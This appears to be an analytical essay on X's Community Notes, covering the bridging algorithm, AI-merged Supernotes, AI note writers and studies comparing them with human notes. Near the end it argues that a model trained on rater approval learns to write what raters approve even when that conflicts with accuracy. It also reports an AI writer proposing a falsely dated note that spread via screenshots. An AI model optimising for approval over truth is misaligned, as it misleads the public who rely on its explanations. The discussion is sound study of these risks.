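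If nine in ten raters lean left, the partisan note has the higher average rating. But X ranks notes by the note term, which is much higher for the bridging note because the model attributes the left's high ratings of the partisan note to a shared viewpoint. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) gives X's threshold for display as 0.4, so X would show the bridging note and hold back the partisan one.

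The software has to estimate the note term from the ratings it receives. If only left-leaning people have rated a note, their approval could reflect its quality or its politics, and the fitting procedure attributes it to politics as far as the data allow. The procedure also pulls every note term towards zero, and only a good number of ratings can overcome that pull, as Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. A sound note with few ratings will therefore score low.

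### Merging notes that failed separately

About nine in ten posts with a proposed note never display one. De and colleagues suspected that many notes sound one-sided and that useful facts are often scattered across several notes. One post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. According to the first note, he had no authority to do so. According to the second, he wouldn't do it, and according to the third, his administration planned to keep medical debt out of credit reports. None had enough support to appear. A Supernote is an AI-written merger of such notes. The one for this post combined the first and third notes and left out the second.

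The system produces a Supernote in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidates from different selections of the existing notes.
2. For each candidate, software draws a random jury of past raters and predicts how each would rate it. The prediction uses the post, the candidate, and the rater's generosity and viewpoint scores.
3. The Community Notes algorithm turns the predicted ratings into a helpfulness score.
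4. Filters remove candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, or that contain new links. The highest-scoring candidate left is the Supernote.

This jury has a firmer basis than PERPL's simulated readers because De and colleagues built it from 2.1 million ratings by real people. In tests on old posts, it identified the note with the highest actual score 70% of the time, but only 49% of the time when a post had more than three notes.

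Forty-two Americans, split evenly between left and right, then compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a second test with 20 people, the jury's choice beat a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time, so the jury improves on merging alone.

However, when the researchers ran the participants' ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. Both are below 0.4, even though the experiment used only posts for which the jury predicted a Supernote score above 0.4. Each note had only about five raters, so the pull towards zero may explain the shortfall. The experiment gives good evidence that people prefer merged notes, but it doesn't show how many of them X would have displayed.

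Supernotes also add no new research, so they can repeat a weak argument from the notes they merge. The one about Biden cites the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans as showing that he could not cancel medical debt, but the writer of the first note only inferred that the ruling extended to medical debt.

### AI as writer, people as judges

A Supernote can't exist until people have written notes to merge. In 2025, Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed letting AI write notes from scratch while only people rate them. They argue that readers' trust in the system depends more on who rates the notes than on who writes them. They also propose training models on the ratings. One model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, and the predicted note term would be the writing model's reward.

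The proposal acknowledges that a model rewarded for helpfulness scores might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or so inoffensive that they all sound the same. Volunteers might also lose interest in writing, and there might be more notes than they could rate. X still admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

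### A field test with unequal exposure

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system skipped 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. 42,521 raters gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

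Human notes reached helpful status more often than AI notes (18.02% against 13.07%), but they often had a head start, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median human note also collected 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

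Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings instead of final scores, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between notes. Second, they kept only the raters who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, and ran the Community Notes algorithm again on those ratings. AI notes now had an average score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a significant difference. Of the AI notes, 2.40% would have reached helpful status, compared with 1.89% of the human notes, but this difference was not significant. The second correction ensures that the same people judged both notes, but some may have learned from one note before rating the other.

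Results by political leaning are less even than the paper's summary, which is that AI notes got more positive ratings across the political spectrum. That holds for the raw percentages in each group. In the statistical model, the AI's advantage on the scale from 0 to 1 was 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.095 among left-leaning ones, but only 0.012 among right-leaning ones. A second version of the model uses the exact viewpoint score *f*:

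AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

This gives AI notes an advantage of about 0.05 with the left-leaning rater in the windmill example, whose score is −0.8. With the right-leaning rater, whose score is 0.8, the advantage is −0.09, so this person would prefer the human notes. The advantage disappears at a score of about 0.55. AI notes therefore appealed more to the centre and the moderate left than to the firm right, but a note needs support from both sides to appear.

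The AI notes' overall advantage was also small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, the AI note's was higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note's was higher 13.2% of the time. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2% for human notes) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But they were also more likely to consider AI notes unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), in many cases because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

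### A favourable study and a cooler one

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by an American think tank, covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. The 24 active accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Because most notes never receive a verdict, the study also calculates a verdict success rate:

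success rate = helpful ÷ (helpful + not helpful)

This was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones.

The comparison has several weaknesses. People can also write notes arguing that a post is *not* misleading, which X doesn't intend to display. These made up 17.6% of human notes, and leaving them out would raise the human display rate to at most about 10.8%. The choice of posts probably matters more. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people write about anything, including large numbers of cryptocurrency scams. In Li and Bakker's sample of flagged posts, human notes reached helpful status about twice as often as human notes in general. Applying R Street's formula to that sample gives success rates of 92% for AI and 81% for people, which cuts the AI's lead by about half.

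The success rate also leaves out notes that X's software holds back because their early ratings are sharply polarised. Those notes failed to satisfy readers who disagree, so the rate is a poor measure of a writer's ability to reach both sides.

The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) was more reserved. It found that, among rated notes, people judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, though the rate varied widely between AI writers. Its data ended in early November 2025, when well over three-quarters of the notes since September were still unrated. R Street had five more months of data, including the busiest month for AI writers, so its figures deserve more weight on how often notes succeed.

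CJR reports that an AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note dating a news clip of a protest in Boston to 2017, when the clip was from October 2025. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it, and screenshots of it became the basis for a since-deleted post by Senator Ted Cruz. The bridging test had worked, but the false explanation still reached the public, which success rates can't show. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes from the same writer between 1 September and mid-November.

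### Arguing with the person who writes

AI can also help people write notes that the other side will accept. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025), 893 Democrats and Republicans each wrote a note on a political post. They then revised it after receiving feedback from GPT-4 that opposed the note, supported it or merely restated it. Another 1,354 people from both parties rated the original and revised notes.

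Writers used less of the feedback when it contained counterarguments. When they did use it, however, counterarguments were associated with larger improvements than supportive comments, as judged by both Democrats and Republicans. Telling writers that the feedback came from an AI rather than a human expert made no significant difference. The writer of the partisan windmill note might learn from such feedback that a badly sited turbine may never generate as much energy as it took to build, and add the concession that makes the note acceptable to a sceptic.

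The evidence for this is weaker than the design suggests. The researchers assigned the type of feedback at random, but the writers decided how much of it to use, and those who used more may already have been more careful writers. The researchers also measured use by how similar the final note was to the feedback, so a high score could mean that a writer had thought hard or had copied GPT-4's sentences.

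The published measure of improvement also has a problem. It divides the change in a note's rating by its initial rating, but the ratings are standardised, so a below-average note starts with a negative number. If such a note rises from −0.5 to 0.1, the formula gives 0.6 ÷ −0.5 = −1.2, which counts as a decline. Unless the actual calculation avoided this, many notes are in the wrong category.

### AI note writing in late 2026

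Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, and warned that power over the system was passing to a tiny group. X itself probably holds much of that power. Its Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, who work at X. The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026.

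New AI writers have to pass automatic checks on their 50 latest notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a model trained on past ratings must find that enough of them address the claim without adding opinion. After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) ÷ all notes

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Human writers, who face no such limit, average a hit rate of about 1.4% on notes with enough ratings to judge. Of the 65 AI accounts that began the entry process, 19 are still active.

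The Community Writer goes further than these rules require. One model predicts which posts could get a helpful note, two versions of Grok write drafts, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. X's developers trained one of the two writing models on what people had found helpful, much as the 2025 proposal suggested. After publication, software checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time, and the Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings. It also removes many weak notes before raters can reject them, so R Street's success rate would overstate this writer's performance.

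People still write notes on posts that AI does not. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 30% had no AI proposal and 42% had no human one. Miller and colleagues find that human notes often do well on topics that move fast or need nuance.

Notes written jointly by AI and people have been less successful. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions up to early May. Revision improved the notes, though the improvements were smaller when suggestions came from people with extreme viewpoints. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and most people who rated a first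 version did not rate the second. Collaborative notes may also address harder material, since 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other note.

### Notes without a verdict

Bridging leaves most proposed explanations unpublished. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that, of the notes calling a post misleading up to March 2025, 11.97% reached helpful status, raters rejected 2.81%, and the remaining 85.22% had no verdict. In early 2025, half of the notes that reached helpful status did so more than 15 hours after the original post.

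Some notes remain undecided because they have too few ratings, and others because raters disagree. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for display. More raters, or fewer hopeless notes taking up their time, would help these. The other 46% had at least ten ratings but no agreement. Supernotes or AI counterarguments could help some of these, which may need better wording. AI writers also reduce the delay. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

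### Raters are not the public

The people who have to agree on a note are volunteers. To join, they need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). A note that satisfies both left-leaning and right-leaning volunteers may still not satisfy people who would never volunteer or who don't use X.

Volunteers can also organise to block a note. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that reached helpful status in about three hours. The account it corrected then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty other such appeals. Requiring agreement across viewpoints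 protects well against a one-sided push to publish a note, but less well against a push to block one, because a single side can withhold its agreement.

The model also bridges only the divide it finds in the ratings, which is mainly political. It has no term for the difference between professional fact-checkers and the public, and the 280-character limit leaves no room for the search record that fact-checkers want. A newsroom could adapt the method by having both groups rate several versions of an explanation and choosing one that both rate well. If no version satisfied both groups, the newsroom would have good reason to give them different amounts of detail.

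### Agreement without accuracy

The rating formula has no term for truth. If people on both sides believe the same falsehood, a note that repeats it can get a high note term. A note claiming that every turbine generates as much energy as it took to build within six months might pass if it were politely worded and linked to a respectable source, because few raters would know that turbines in poor locations take longer.

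The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But vaccines are a subject with many authoritative sources, and the study dates from 2024, before AI writers. Miller and colleagues' own evaluation covers ratings, views and speed, but does not independently check whether the notes were true. Such a check is more important now, because a model trained on raters' approval will learn to write whatever raters approve of. Approved notes may usually be accurate, but when approval and accuracy conflict, the training rewards approval.

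Li and colleagues suggest helping raters with a debate between two AIs, one attacking the note and one defending it. But in the ED2D experiment, debates misled readers when the system reached the wrong verdict. A more reliable safeguard would be for professional fact-checkers to examine a random sample of displayed notes every month and publish the error rate.

### True explanations that divide people

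The most serious cost of bridging is that an accurate explanation can stay hidden because one side dislikes it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country and period:

| Election | Election notes that reached helpful status | All notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
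| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The figure was 39% for notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. These rates alone can't establish that X withheld good explanations, because the election notes may have been worse. But Mohammadi and Yasseri cite a report that 74% of accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 American election never appeared, so X did withhold at least some good explanations.

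Defenders of bridging can reply that a note that only one side accepts would persuade few people on the other, and that displaying many such notes would erode the trust the system depends on. Better writing may also help. R Street found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones, though that still leaves about five out of six AI notes that did not. An AI writer that X rewards for its hit rate also has an incentive to avoid divisive claims. The Community Writer already skips posts that seem unlikely to get a helpful note, which saves raters' time but may leave the most disputed claims to whoever is still willing to write about them.

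A fact-checking organisation doesn't have to accept this trade-off. X uses bridging to decide both which text is best and whether to publish anything, but an organisation with its own editorial standards needs it only to choose the text. Its editors could decide what every draft must include, as with tailored versions, and then let a politically mixed panel choose among the drafts. If the panel split over the windmill claim, the organisation would still publish the verdict, and its editors would learn from the disagreement which sentence to work on.
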